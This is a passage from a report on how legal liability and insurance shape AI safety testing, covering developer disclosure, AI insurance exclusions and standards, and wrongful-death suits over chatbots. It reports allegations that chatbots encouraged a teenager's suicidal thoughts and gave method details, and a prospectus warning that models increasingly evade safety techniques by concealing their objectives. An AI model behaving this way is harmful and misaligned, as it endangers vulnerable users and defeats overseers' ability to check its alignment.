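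The average score for reporting on bias fell from 0.87 for models released in 2023 to 0.58 in 2024 and 0.57 in the first three quarters of 2025. It recovered to 1.09 in the third quarter of 2025, but only 11 models came out in that quarter, and the average depends heavily on which companies released one. Meta reported on bias in detail for its early Llama models but only vaguely for its most recent release in the sample. An employee of a for-profit company told the researchers that bias was not a priority and that, in the current political climate, "it's something we downplay."

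### Silence where developers can be sued

Privacy is the better test of whether developers report extensively on matters where they can be sued, because the study's privacy category also covers the reproduction of copyrighted text. The average privacy score hardly changed after 2023, even as the *New York Times*, music publishers and authors went to court. It was 0.26 in 2023, 0.32 in 2024 and 0.23 in the first three quarters of 2025. If lawsuits led developers to publish more test results, the score should have risen. None of the 22 reports from the second quarter of 2025 evaluated privacy.

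The companies facing the largest potential losses were not consistently more open. Google averaged 1.27 on privacy across 15 releases, and OpenAI averaged 0.47 across 17. Anthropic, which later agreed to the $1.5 billion copyright settlement, averaged 0.11, equivalent to one vague mention across nine releases.

Reuel and colleagues attribute the gap in privacy reporting to a lack of reliable methods, but that seems only partly right. Tests for memorised text are fairly simple, and OpenAI's expert ran thousands of prompts once the company was defending a lawsuit. Legal caution explains the gap at least as well. The researchers found that developers report least where bad results could cause trouble with regulators or harm their reputation, and they recommend legal protection for companies that publish results in good faith.

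The same caution can lead a company to run a test but not publish the result. One interviewee said that evaluations often happen only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another listed compliance and risk reduction among the reasons for testing. A developer that tested thoroughly for copyright problems but kept the results private would score 0, the same as one that had never considered copyright.

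AI developers also publish little about child sexual abuse material, even though the legal exposure is extreme. *Position* (2026), a paper on AI-generated material of this kind, reports an audit of the public documentation for 14 widely used image and video generators. Only the cards for OpenAI's two Sora models had sections on child safety and such material. Midjourney and Grok Imagine had no public card. The audit did not examine safeguards, and some of these companies may well test for the problem without disclosing it.

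The study of social impacts cannot be used to compare legal risks with catastrophic ones. It excludes joint evaluations with the UK AI Security Institute, METR and Apollo Research because they cover subjects such as biosecurity, which fall outside its seven categories. Defamation has no category of its own either. The scores also measure how fully a report describes a test, so a detailed account of a bad test can get a 3.

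*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), a project by the same research coalition, suggests that outsiders still supply most public safety results. It covers about 102,000 results on 635 benchmarks. Developers were the only source of results for 15.1% of the pairings of a model with an agent benchmark, but for 0.8% of those with a safety benchmark. The collection relies heavily on leaderboards and contributed records, so it may miss results that appear only in system cards.

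### A study that could detect crowding out

Neither survey measured how much effort companies put into each kind of test, or how that effort changed when their legal exposure changed. With both figures for companies whose exposure rose and for a comparison group, the effect on severe-harm testing would be

effect = change at the exposed companies − change at the comparison companies.

Suppose a court ruling raises the copyright risk for some developers but not others. The invented figures below are staff-weeks of testing per company per year.

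| Invented example | Before the ruling | After the ruling | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed companies, copyright tests | 20 | 60 | +40 |
| Exposed companies, severe-harm tests | 100 | 110 | +10 |
| Comparison companies, copyright tests | 20 | 30 | +10 |
| Comparison companies, severe-harm tests | 100 | 130 | +30 |

The ruling added 30 weeks of copyright testing (40 minus 10) and left severe-harm testing 20 weeks lower than it would otherwise have been (10 minus 30). Each extra week on copyright displaced two-thirds of a week on severe harm, even though the exposed companies did more severe-harm testing than before. If severe-harm testing at the comparison companies had also grown by only 10 weeks, there would be no sign of crowding out, but severe harm's share of the exposed companies' tests would still have fallen from 83% to 65%. A survey that counts shares, as *Bench-2-CoP* does,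 would report the same decline in both cases.

The number of prompts is a poor measure of testing effort, for the same reasons that prompt counts make MMLU look so important. Researchers would need working hours by specialty, spending, computing time and the dates of tests relative to release, including for tests that companies never published. They would also have to record tests that companies handed to outside evaluators, since a test that seems to have been displaced may have moved to one of them.

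Companies that prioritize severe harm would need to grade their tests by severity, and existing benchmarks offer little help. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks and finds that only 36 distinguish between levels of harm. Only 14 of those include a principled reason for their levels.

Yu and colleagues are more useful on legal exposure. They estimate a platform's yearly copyright liability by multiplying the number of user requests, the share of requests that try to provoke a copyright failure, the model's failure rate on a copyright test, the chance that a failure leads to a legal claim, and the average damages. For GPT-4 Turbo on a platform with 3.6 million requests a year, the result is roughly $10,000. Each factor is a rough guess, and the method covers only outputs, so its estimate would have excluded Anthropic's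 settlement. But it could help rank companies by how much a ruling on outputs would affect them.

A copyright ruling would suit such a study better than a lawsuit over a death, because a death may alarm engineers into running more severe-harm tests regardless of legal risk. Engineers would learn nothing new about weapons or suicide from a copyright ruling. The records would have to start well before the ruling, since companies adopted copyright controls long before they paid any large claims. Developers also watch lawsuits against their competitors, and if those that were not sued add copyright tests too, the comparison will understate the effect.

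Leading developers are too few for reliable statistics, but there are thousands of deployers. Microsoft already makes a copyright test a condition of its indemnity. A cloud company planning a similar condition could first introduce it for a random half of its customers and record which tests both halves ran. If the customers with the new condition ran fewer tests for self-harm or dangerous advice than the others, the copyright test would have displaced those tests. Promptfoo's servers could supply some of the data.

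An experiment on deployers would reveal little about developers, whose biologists are unlikely to work on tests involving song lyrics. The best evidence about developers would be internal staffing records from the last weeks before a release, which show who switched from one test to another and who ordered it. A regulator or a court could demand these records, but an outside researcher would need the company's consent.

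## AI losses that insurers exclude and tests that they ask for

An insurer can push a company to test its AI systems by charging less to clients that run a certain test or turning away those that don't, much as Microsoft makes its copyright indemnity depend on a test report. An insurer could ask for a weapons test on the same terms, but it will usually ask for a test only if doing so saves it money. The tests insurers ask for therefore depend on the losses they expect to pay.

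### Losses that an insurer can price

Liability insurance pays claims that others bring against a company, and usually the cost of defending against them. To set a premium, the insurer estimates how often its clients will face claims and how large those claims will be. This works well for car accidents, which are frequent and mostly unrelated to one another. AI risks are harder to price. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) points out that insurers have little loss history and that one AI fault can produce thousands of identical claims at once.

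An insurer with 1,000 clients, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million claim in a given year, expects ten claims a year, or $10 million. If the claims are independent, it will receive more than 20 in fewer than one year in 500, so an insurer with $100 million in reserve is very unlikely to run out of money.

Suppose that all 1,000 clients use the same AI model, and that a fault in it will hit either all of them or none. Each client still has a 1% chance of a claim, and the insurer's average yearly cost remains $10 million. But the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100, and in the other year it owes $1 billion and goes bankrupt. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the *Financial Times* in 2025 that insurers could absorb a loss of several hundred million dollars at one company, but not a mistake by an AI provider that caused thousands of losses at once.

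Insurers protect themselves partly through policy limits, which cap what they pay. For each risk,

insurer's expected payment = probability of a claim × the smaller of the loss and the policy limit.

The policy limit affects an insurer much as scarce assets affect a judgment-proof company. In the invented example below, the limit is $10 million, and the client can run a test that halves either risk.

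| Invented example | Routine claim | Disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Probability in a year | 5% | 0.01% |
| Loss | $1 million | $10 billion |
| Expected harm | $50,000 | $1 million |
| Insurer's expected payment | $50,000 | $1,000 |
| Saving to the insurer from the test | $25,000 | $500 |
| Harm that the test spares others | $25,000 | $500,000 |

If each test cost $5,000, the insurer could offer a premium discount that covered the routine test and still save money. It would have no financial reason to pay for the disaster test, even though that test does twenty times as much good.

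The losses that worry insurers most sometimes differ from those that worry the public most. A faulty update that made shopping chatbots at 10,000 stores promise refunds the stores didn't owe could ruin an insurer without hurting anyone. If a terrorist used a model to make a biological weapon, thousands of people could die, but the claims would probably fall on a single developer, whose insurers would pay no more than the policy limit. The two kinds of loss can overlap, as when a medical model recommends the wrong dose at hundreds of hospitals. In that case, an insurer has a strong reason to care how the developer tested the model, because no single hospital's tests would protect the insurer from the shared fault.

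### Three optional exclusions

Most American businesses buy commercial general liability insurance, which has two main parts. Coverage A pays for bodily injury and property damage. Coverage B pays for "personal and advertising injury", which includes libel, slander, invasion of privacy, false arrest, and copyright infringement in an advertisement.

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), owned by the data company Verisk, writes the standard forms that most of these policies use. In January 2026 it introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI.

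| Form | Policy it changes | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Products and completed operations | Bodily injury and property damage |

The last form applies to a separate policy for harm caused by a company's products or finished work. Insurers had asked for a way to deal with the new risk, according to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from Big “I”, a trade association of insurance agents.

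The exclusions are short and broad. Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), the one-page text of CG 40 48, removes cover for any personal and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI, which it defines as a machine-learning system, trained on data, that can create content or responses. American courts tend to read "arising out of" broadly. Insurance Business' *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* gives the example of a contractor who uses AI for a single estimate on an otherwise conventional job.

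The definition may also miss some of the losses that insurers fear. To illustrate the danger of thousands of simultaneous claims, Lyons describes a miscalibrated vision system that passes a whole run of defective parts. A court could decide that sorting parts into good and bad is neither content nor a response.

A company's choice of tests could depend on which exclusion form its insurer uses. Under CG 40 48, the company pays if its chatbot libels someone, but the insurer still pays if the chatbot's advice injures someone. A company that cares only about its own money would then test for libel first. Under CG 40 47, the company pays for both, so it has more reason to test for both, at least until the damages exceed its assets. Victims bear any loss beyond that, because no insurer covers it.

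It would therefore be useful to know how many insurers choose each form. If many insurers used only CG 40 48, that would suggest that they worry more about defamation and privacy than about injuries, and it would push their clients towards the same priorities. The existence of CG 40 47 shows that at least some insurers also want to avoid covering injuries caused by AI.

These forms change copyright coverage less than they appear to. The standard policy already covered infringement only in the client's own advertisements, so it would not have covered most claims over a chatbot reciting a novel to a customer. It also excludes most Coverage B claims against companies whose business is internet search or online content. A developer like OpenAI would have needed other insurance for such claims even before 2026.

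### Filings, lawsuits and renewals

Insurers have shown great interest in the exclusions, but it is unclear how many policies include them. Insurance Business reports 4,078 filing records, with supporting filings reaching a monthly peak of 413 by February. Of the 4,078 records, 3,955 (97%) involve types of insurance that contractors and small businesses commonly buy. The number of insurers involved is much smaller because American insurers file state by state and often for several products. A filing also allows an insurer to use a form but does not require it to do so.

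*What construction companies should know*, by the insurance broker Gallagher, says that CG 40 47 is beginning to appear on policies. Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the forms, told Insurance Journal that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told the magazine that she expects insurers to quickly add some kind of AI exclusion to most types of policy. But she said that broad exclusions could drive customers away, and that some insurers may prefer to cover AI risks for a higher premium.

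Lam defends exclusions on the grounds that without them an insurer might refuse to cover a client at all. This is a fair point for a builder who mainly needs insurance against falling scaffolding, but the resulting policy doesn't help someone injured by the builder's AI software.

Some exclusions go further than ISO's. Insurance Journal describes one from Berkley for policies that protect companies and their managers against claims over poor decisions, professional errors and the handling of benefit plans. It excludes claims over the use or development of AI and over a client's policies and procedures for AI. If shareholders sued directors for approving a badly tested chatbot, the directors would probably have to pay their own lawyers. That risk could lead a board to ask for more tests of every kind, although shareholders are more likely to sue over large financial losses than over the death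 of someone unconnected to the company.

Most of the claims that insurers see are not about physical harm. Insurance Journal cites a Gallagher study which found that AI-related lawsuits rose by 978% between 2021 and 2025, and by 137% in 2025 alone. Patent claims made up 11.9% of cases and copyright claims 11.2%. Another 10.2% were "personal injury" claims, which here means things like privacy violations and misuse of personal data. An insurer that based its testing requirements on this record would start with intellectual property and privacy. Insurers also exclude bodily injury, even though they have few such cases to go on, so the uncertainty itself seems to worry them.

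### What OpenAI and Anthropic have insured

AI developers need far more insurance than ordinary businesses do, and they have trouble finding it. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had obtained cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks with Aon's help. Another person familiar with the policy said the amount was much lower. Everyone the newspaper spoke to agreed that the cover fell far short of OpenAI's possible losses in court. Even $300 million would have paid only a fifth of Anthropic's settlement with authors.

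OpenAI had also considered setting aside investors' money to pay claims, including through a captive, an insurance company owned by the company it insures. A captive can organise the money well, but because OpenAI would own it, it wouldn't bring in an outsider with a reason to demand tests, such as a weapons test.

Anthropic warned in its prospectus of 26 October 2026 that its current insurance "may not provide sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). It also warned that no single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", may have enough capacity to cover the harm from a catastrophe (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Anthropic also doubts whether insurers have the expertise, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI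 Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that insurance did not cover all of Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement, and that the company has given indemnities with no upper limit. Since the start of 2024, Anthropic has promised in its commercial terms to defend business customers against copyright claims over Claude's output. Under an unlimited indemnity, a developer's potential losses grow with its customers' businesses, and few insurers would cover those losses without limiting how much they pay.

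These facts fit the idea that Anthropic has a strong financial reason to test for copyright problems, since it bears much of the cost itself. They don't show that it tests less for catastrophes, because it is largely uninsured for those too and, with $16.3 billion of revenue in half a year, can afford both kinds of test. The indemnities are more relevant to output tests than the settlement, which was over downloaded books.

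According to EconoTimes, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that it may delay, restrict or cancel a model's release if its evaluations show that more testing is needed, and that this could hurt its competitive position. A safety test could therefore lose the company sales or give a rival a head start. The warning doesn't cover copyright testing.

Investors who lose money can sue over risks that a company left out of its prospectus, so lawyers prefer to mention everything. About 94 of the filing's roughly 300 pages concern risks, by Nolan's count, but the length of these warnings is poor evidence of how worried Anthropic is about each risk. The admission about insurance is better evidence, because it makes the shares less attractive and an ordinary software company would not need to make it. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains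 that the filing has little about the risks to anyone but investors, and argues that AI needs a second kind of prospectus for those.

Like insurers, the members of Anthropic's trust are outsiders with influence over the company. They have no financial stake in it and can generally elect a majority of its directors, and they can ask for a test that no insurer would pay for.

### AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents

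Some insurers see AI as a business opportunity. In 2025, a start-up called the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) introduced AIUC-1, a standard for companies that sell AI agents. An agent that meets the standard gets a certificate, which can help the seller get insurance and reassure customers. One of AIUC's founders, Rajiv Dattani, used to help run METR, which tests models for dangerous capabilities, so the company has some knowledge of catastrophic risk.

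To earn the certificate, a company has to pass an audit of its policies and a set of technical tests. The British standards body BSI offers the audit of policies and controls, according to its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, and the American firm Schellman was the first accredited auditor. Zeno.FM's *AIUC-1*, the summary of a podcast with Dattani, describes thousands of simulated attacks on each agent. The audit is annual, and AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter. Repeated testing is better than a single test before launch because the seller may later change the agent's instructions or underlying model.

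The standard has about 50 requirements in six domains.

| Domain | What it covers | Harm mainly at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | Leaks of personal data and trade secrets; infringement of intellectual property | Legal and financial |
| Security | Attacks on the agent; hidden instructions; access rights | Legal and financial |
| Safety | Harmful or off-topic answers | Mixed |
| Reliability | Invented facts; unsafe use of connected software | Mixed |
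| Accountability | Records, compliance with AI laws, telling users they are talking to an AI | Legal |
| Society | Help with cyberattacks; catastrophic misuse | Severe |

Aguardic, a company that sells compliance software, counts 49 requirements. All seven in the data and privacy category are mandatory, and they include preventing leaks of personal data and violations of intellectual property. Of the nine security requirements, some are mandatory and others are optional. The society category has two requirements, or 4% of the total.

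Those two requirements, as summarised in CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*, oblige a company to "implement or document" guardrails against misuse for cyberattacks and against catastrophic misuse, which in the 2025 text meant chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The words "or document" appear to let a company comply by describing safeguards that somebody else built. For example, a seller whose agent runs on Claude could presumably cite Anthropic's protections without testing the agent on any weapons prompts.

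The standard is stricter about ordinary failures. Its 2025 text required outside experts to test an agent at least every three months for harmful outputs such as offensive content, bias, deception and high-risk advice. Other tests covered invented facts and unsafe tool use. The Cloud Security Alliance lists adversarial testing under security and third-party testing under safety.

The data and privacy domain also includes requirements that are not tests. The control texts published by LatticeFlow AI, which sells AI evaluation software, begin with two requirements for written policies, one on the customer data that goes into an AI system and one on its output. A company could meet both without testing its agent. Counting seven against two therefore overstates the contrast with the society domain, but the contrast is real for leaks and harmful answers, where AIUC-1 calls for repeated attacks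 on the agent itself.

This arrangement is defensible because most companies that want a certificate are deployers, and a weapons test would mostly repeat the developer's work if their agents run on unmodified models. But a standard aimed at severe harm would require a company that has modified its model to prove that the original guardrails still work.

AIUC has marketed the linked insurance for mistakes by agents, such as leaking customer data or making unauthorized promises. The voice company ElevenLabs announced in February 2026 that it had obtained such insurance for its agents. The Zeno.FM summary links the cover to Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, and argues that insurance gives the tester "skin in the game".

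That argument holds for insured losses. An ordinary auditor gets paid whether or not the agent later fails, while an auditor whose partners insure the agent loses business, and perhaps money, when it certifies a bad agent. But the auditor has this stake only in losses that the policy covers, and only up to the policy's limit. If an agent helped cause a mass-casualty attack, the insurers would pay no more than for a very large data leak, and less if the policy excluded such attacks.

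Insurers also lack the data to do much better. In a submission to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, AIUC has recommended a common system for classifying AI incidents. The system would record what failed, which control limited the loss and what the consequences were, including customer harm, financial loss, data exposure and "avoided harm". Recording near misses would be especially useful for severe risks, because insurers have almost no other data on disasters that happen once in a century. But a company has to notice a near miss and report it, and its lawyers may advise against reporting it.

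### A policy for chatbots that get worse

Armilla, a Canadian company, sells a different kind of AI insurance, which several insurers at Lloyd's began backing in 2025. The *Financial Times* reported that the policy covers legal claims from customers and others harmed by a faulty AI tool if the tool performs worse than expected. For example, if a chatbot's share of correct answers fell from 95% when the policy began to 85%, the insurers might pay for the resulting claims. Armilla assesses the model first to learn what performance to expect, and can decline to insure a bad one.

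Munich Re, a large reinsurer (a company that insures other insurers), has sold cover since 2018 that backs a promise that an AI system will reach an agreed level of performance. It assesses the system before providing the cover. The client therefore needs a test that produces a reliable number and has to repeat it over time. AIUC-1 instead covers whether an agent resists particular attacks and whether the company has certain policies.

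Both approaches suit frequent failures. If a chatbot answers 100,000 questions a year, it gives 5,000 wrong answers at 95% accuracy and 15,000 at 85%, so even a test of a few hundred questions would detect the decline. If one answer leads to a death, accuracy falls by a thousandth of a percentage point. No test of average accuracy would detect that, and the insurers could argue that the chatbot had performed as expected. A tester would have to look for that failure specifically, as Microsoft's red team does when it plays distressed users.

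Accuracy tests also address neither legal liability nor severe harm. Insurers like them because accuracy can be measured and priced. If an insurer demands accuracy tests from a small deployer, they could take up an engineer's time as easily as copyright tests could.

### Insurers as private regulators

Many people hope that insurers will do for AI what they did for buildings and cars. Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue set out the general argument in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012). Insurers see claims from many companies and learn which precautions work. They can charge less to clients who take those precautions, inspect clients' premises and refuse to renew reckless clients' policies. They also lose money when they misjudge a risk, which government inspectors don't. AIUC's founders apply this argument to AI in *Underwriting Superintelligence* (2025). Their examples include the fire insurers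 who set up laboratories to test electrical equipment in the 1890s.

Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz replied in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022) that insurers often do much less than this. If an insurer spends money to find out which precautions work, its competitors will copy the findings. Clients dislike intrusive inspections and can move to an insurer that asks fewer questions. Raising the premium, lowering the limit or excluding the risk is often cheaper than making a client safer. Verisk's forms are an example, because an insurer that has excluded all AI losses no longer has a financial reason to care how its clients test.

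Cyber insurance fits parts of both accounts. Lyons compares the present exclusions with those that insurers introduced about twenty years ago, after finding that ordinary policies covered hacking losses the insurers had never priced. A market for separate cyber policies followed. For years many cyber insurers relied on questionnaires, but when ransomware claims rose sharply around 2020, they began to require measures such as a second login step. Insurers did act as regulators, but only after they had learned from frequent losses which measures to require.

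Insurers cannot learn this way from AI catastrophes. If they follow the same pattern, they will first ask for tests against leaks, false statements and agents' costly mistakes, and will ask for weapons tests only if somebody makes them pay for harm involving weapons. In the invented example of the $10 million policy, the insurer would save fifty times as much from the routine test as from the severe-harm test. Insurers' demands could then crowd out severe-harm testing if a client with little time before launch skipped it to meet them. However, no insurer, broker or client is known to have described such a case, and AIUC-1 does introduce the subject of weapons to companies that might never have considered it.

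Nuclear power is the best example of insurers taking rare disasters seriously. Serious nuclear accidents are extremely rare, but American nuclear insurers still send engineers to inspect plants and adjust premiums based on what they find. Drawing on this history in a paper on liability and insurance, Trout expects insurers of AI catastrophes to behave similarly. With no past losses to count, they would have to model how a catastrophe might happen, monitor developers and press for stricter rules.

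But nuclear insurers work under unusual laws. Congress required plant owners to buy insurance, limited the total liability and, in practice, directed accident claims to the owner, so insurers know what they may have to pay. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* similarly concludes that insurance could do a lot to reduce catastrophic risk from frontier AI, but is unlikely to do so without government intervention.

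A large insurer might also care about losses beyond its liability policies. Munich Re reinsures lives as well as businesses, so an engineered pandemic would cause it large losses even if it had never insured an AI developer. This gives it some reason to ask every AI client to test its models for weapons risks, but a weak one, because one client's test would barely change Munich Re's own risk and competing life insurers would share the benefit without paying for it.

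Insurers also need to distinguish careful developers from careless ones, which may be getting harder. Nolan reports Anthropic's warning that its models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that this may make it harder for the company to measure their alignment. An insurer can check whether a nuclear plant has a working backup pump, but if a developer can't be sure of its own model's objectives, insurers can't set premium discounts for good behaviour very accurately.

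### When private insurance runs out

Proposals to fix the insurance market have different aims. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) proposes four policy interventions to build a strong American market for AI insurance. Allen, who works at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, wants insurance to speed up the adoption of AI. Most businesses that hesitate to adopt AI worry about ordinary losses, so a market could meet that aim well and still leave catastrophes uninsured. It might also greatly increase testing for leaks and errors without changing testing for weapons.

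*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that the state insure AI developers against catastrophes that private insurers cannot cover. No private insurer can promise to pay for a disaster whose losses exceed what the industry could pay, and after human extinction there would be nobody to pay. The state would charge each developer a compulsory fee in advance, based on the risk that it creates. This would give developers a reason to reduce the risk, even though the insurance might not pay out in the worst case.

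The fee could change which test the developer runs first in the first invented example. There, a copyright test would save the developer $15 million, while a test that cut a 0.1% risk of a $1 trillion catastrophe by a tenth would save only $2 million. A fee equal to the whole expected harm would be $1 billion. The catastrophe test would lower that fee by $100 million, so the developer would run it first.

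The difficulty is knowing that the risk is 0.1%. Trout would ask experts, including people at the developers themselves, who know the most but also have a reason to give low numbers. To keep them honest, the state would use a scoring method that the psychologist Drazen Prelec called the Bayesian truth serum. Each expert gives an answer and also predicts how the others will answer. An answer then earns roughly

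score = log(share of experts who gave it ÷ share that the experts predicted).

If the experts predict, on average, that 20% of them will put the risk above 1%, and 30% do, that answer earns log 1.5, or about 0.4. If only 10% do, it loses about 0.7. A separate score rewards accurate predictions. The method works because people who hold a view tend to think it more common than others do. Prelec showed that, under certain assumptions, each expert does best to answer truthfully if the others do.

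Even truthful experts might all be wrong in the same direction on this subject. A tenfold error would change the developer's $1 billion fee to $100 million or $10 billion. Employees of one developer could also agree in advance on what to say. The fee would at least give developers a reason to publish their tests, since a weapons test lowers the fee only if the experts hear about it and believe the result. Trout would spend the fees on safety research, giving more public money to projects that developers also chose to support.

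## Lawsuits over deaths linked to chatbots

Families have sued chatbot companies over individual deaths, though no AI catastrophe has yet led to claims of the size that Trout wants the state to insure. These deaths are severe harms that also expose companies to legal liability, so if legal pressure ever leads companies to test more for severe harm, the effect should be visible here.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

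Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. He had spent months on Character.AI, where users talk to invented characters, and had become attached to a chatbot modelled on a character from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google that October. She alleged that the company had designed its characters to seem human and keep children talking. She also alleged that the characters had sexual conversations with her son and responded badly when he spoke of suicide.

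Garcia relied mainly on strict product liability and negligence. In a negligence case, a record of sensible tests can help show that a company took reasonable care. Under strict liability, testing helps mainly by finding the defect before it hurts someone. Either way, the plaintiff must also show that the product contributed to the death, which is hard because suicide usually has several causes.

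Character.AI argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbots' words as speech. On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of the case. She was not prepared at that stage to treat the output as protected speech, and she treated the app as a product for Garcia's claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. She also let claims against Google go ahead. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms, so no jury decided whether the design was defective or caused the death.

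The ruling did not bind other courts, but it mattered to every company with a chatbot because a successful free-speech defence would have nearly eliminated the chance of liability for such deaths, however many there were.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 26 August. In *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025), they allege that ChatGPT encouraged their son's suicidal thoughts, told him about methods and discouraged him from confiding in them. The complaint has seven counts, including strict product liability and negligence, each for defective design and for failure to warn.

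The Raines allege in their suit that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety tests of GPT-4o, the model their son used, into one week to release the model before a Google product. Among other remedies, they want the court to order quarterly audits by an independent monitor.

Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that the family also alleges OpenAI used technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to do so for conversations about self-harm. If that is true, OpenAI's controls matched the lawsuits it then faced, since the *New York Times* had sued it over copyright in 2023 and no family had yet sued it over a death. But the two problems differ in more than legal risk, because refusing to print a song lyric does the user little harm, while abruptly ending a conversation with a suicidal person might do a great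 deal. Platformer, a technology newsletter, notes that there is little agreement on what a chatbot should do in that situation.

OpenAI denied responsibility and said that ChatGPT had encouraged the teenager to seek help, according to Digital Watch's *Stronger safeguards arrive with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 release*. More families sued, and on 30 January 2026 a San Francisco judge grouped the early California cases. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) counts 12 cases, and Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counts 13. One of the cases concerns Suzanne Adams, whose son Stein-Erik Soelberg killed her and then himself. It could make OpenAI liable for the death of someone other than the user. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that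 a federal judge refused to pause a separate suit over Soelberg's own death.

Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, put the number of suits at about two dozen in July, and plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October, mainly over unfounded safety claims. None of the death cases against OpenAI appears to have reached a verdict, so any effect on its testing has come from fear of future payments, as with copyright.

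### What OpenAI tested before and after

In July 2025, OpenAI's system card for ChatGPT agent listed scores for 11 types of forbidden content. Two covered self-harm, one for users who express an intent to hurt themselves and one for requests for self-harm instructions. None covered delusions or emotional dependence on the chatbot.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) came out on 7 August, 19 days before the Raines sued. It included a test for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree with users. OpenAI said it was also researching emotional dependency and mental distress, and that these problems were hard to measure because, though important, they seemed to be rare. It was consulting clinicians on its evaluation methods and expected to share more soon. OpenAI again listed emotional reliance and mental health emergencies among the areas it was working on in *Helping people when they need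 it most*, published on the day of the lawsuit.

OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model on 3 October, after working with more than 170 mental health experts. On 27 October it published two new tests in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). The mental health test covers users who show signs of delusions, psychosis or mania, and the emotional reliance test covers unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT. A language model judges whether each answer breaks OpenAI's policies, and the score is the share of answers that do not.

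OpenAI reran the tests two weeks later for its *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), so the same two models have two sets of scores.

| Test | August model, first report | October model, first report | August model, second report | October model, second report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 27.3% | 92.6% | 25.1% | 94.4% |
| Emotional reliance | 50.7% | 97.6% | 68.8% | 98.6% |
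| Self-harm, intent | 87.4% | 93.3% | 89.3% | 89.3% |
| Self-harm, instructions | 80.5% | 89.0% | 85.8% | 94.3% |

Both reports show a very large improvement on mental health. But the second report shows no improvement on the test closest to the Raine case, in which a user expresses an intent to self-harm. The August model's emotional reliance score also rose by 18 points between the reports, although OpenAI had warned that the new tests might change.

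The gains are probably exaggerated because OpenAI built the tests around conversations that its existing models handled badly. If two equally good models each independently fail a random tenth of conversations, a test made up only of the first model's failures would give that model a score of zero and the second about 90%. This effect can't explain all of the gains, since another model, GPT-5 Thinking, scored only 46.6% on mental health in the second report. The scores are also a poor guide to ordinary use, as OpenAI acknowledges, because many of the test conversations are very long and already contain bad answers from earlier models.

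Human experts found a smaller improvement, though they were comparing against an older model. Platformer reports that they saw 39% to 52% fewer bad responses than GPT-4o gave, and disagreed with one another up to 29% of the time on whether a response was desirable. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, complained that OpenAI revealed almost nothing about the tests beyond the names of the categories.

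Still, it is surprising that OpenAI published a score of 27% while facing a lawsuit over a death, because other plaintiffs can quote it. California law generally bars plaintiffs from using later repairs to prove negligence, but the state's Supreme Court held in 1974 that this rule does not apply to strict product liability. OpenAI may have wanted to show regulators and the public that it had fixed the problem, which it could do only by revealing how bad the earlier scores were. Reuel and colleagues found that developers say far less about their privacy tests.

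### Did the tests last?

OpenAI said that by November 2025 the new tests were part of its standard review before release. GPT-5.1 Instant then scored 88.3% on mental health and 94.5% on emotional reliance, both below the October model. OpenAI released it anyway, so the tests were not a strict barrier to release. Early measurements on real users suggested a slight improvement on mental health, with low statistical confidence.

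OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (May 2026) describes a harder test, in which a simulated user talks to the model at length and adapts to its answers. The score is the share of all the model's replies that follow the rules. This test suits the problem in the Raine case much better than judging a single reply. When the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations.

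| Model | Mental health | Emotional reliance | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 81.8% | 97.6% | 84.2% |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 100% | 99.2% | 97.6% |
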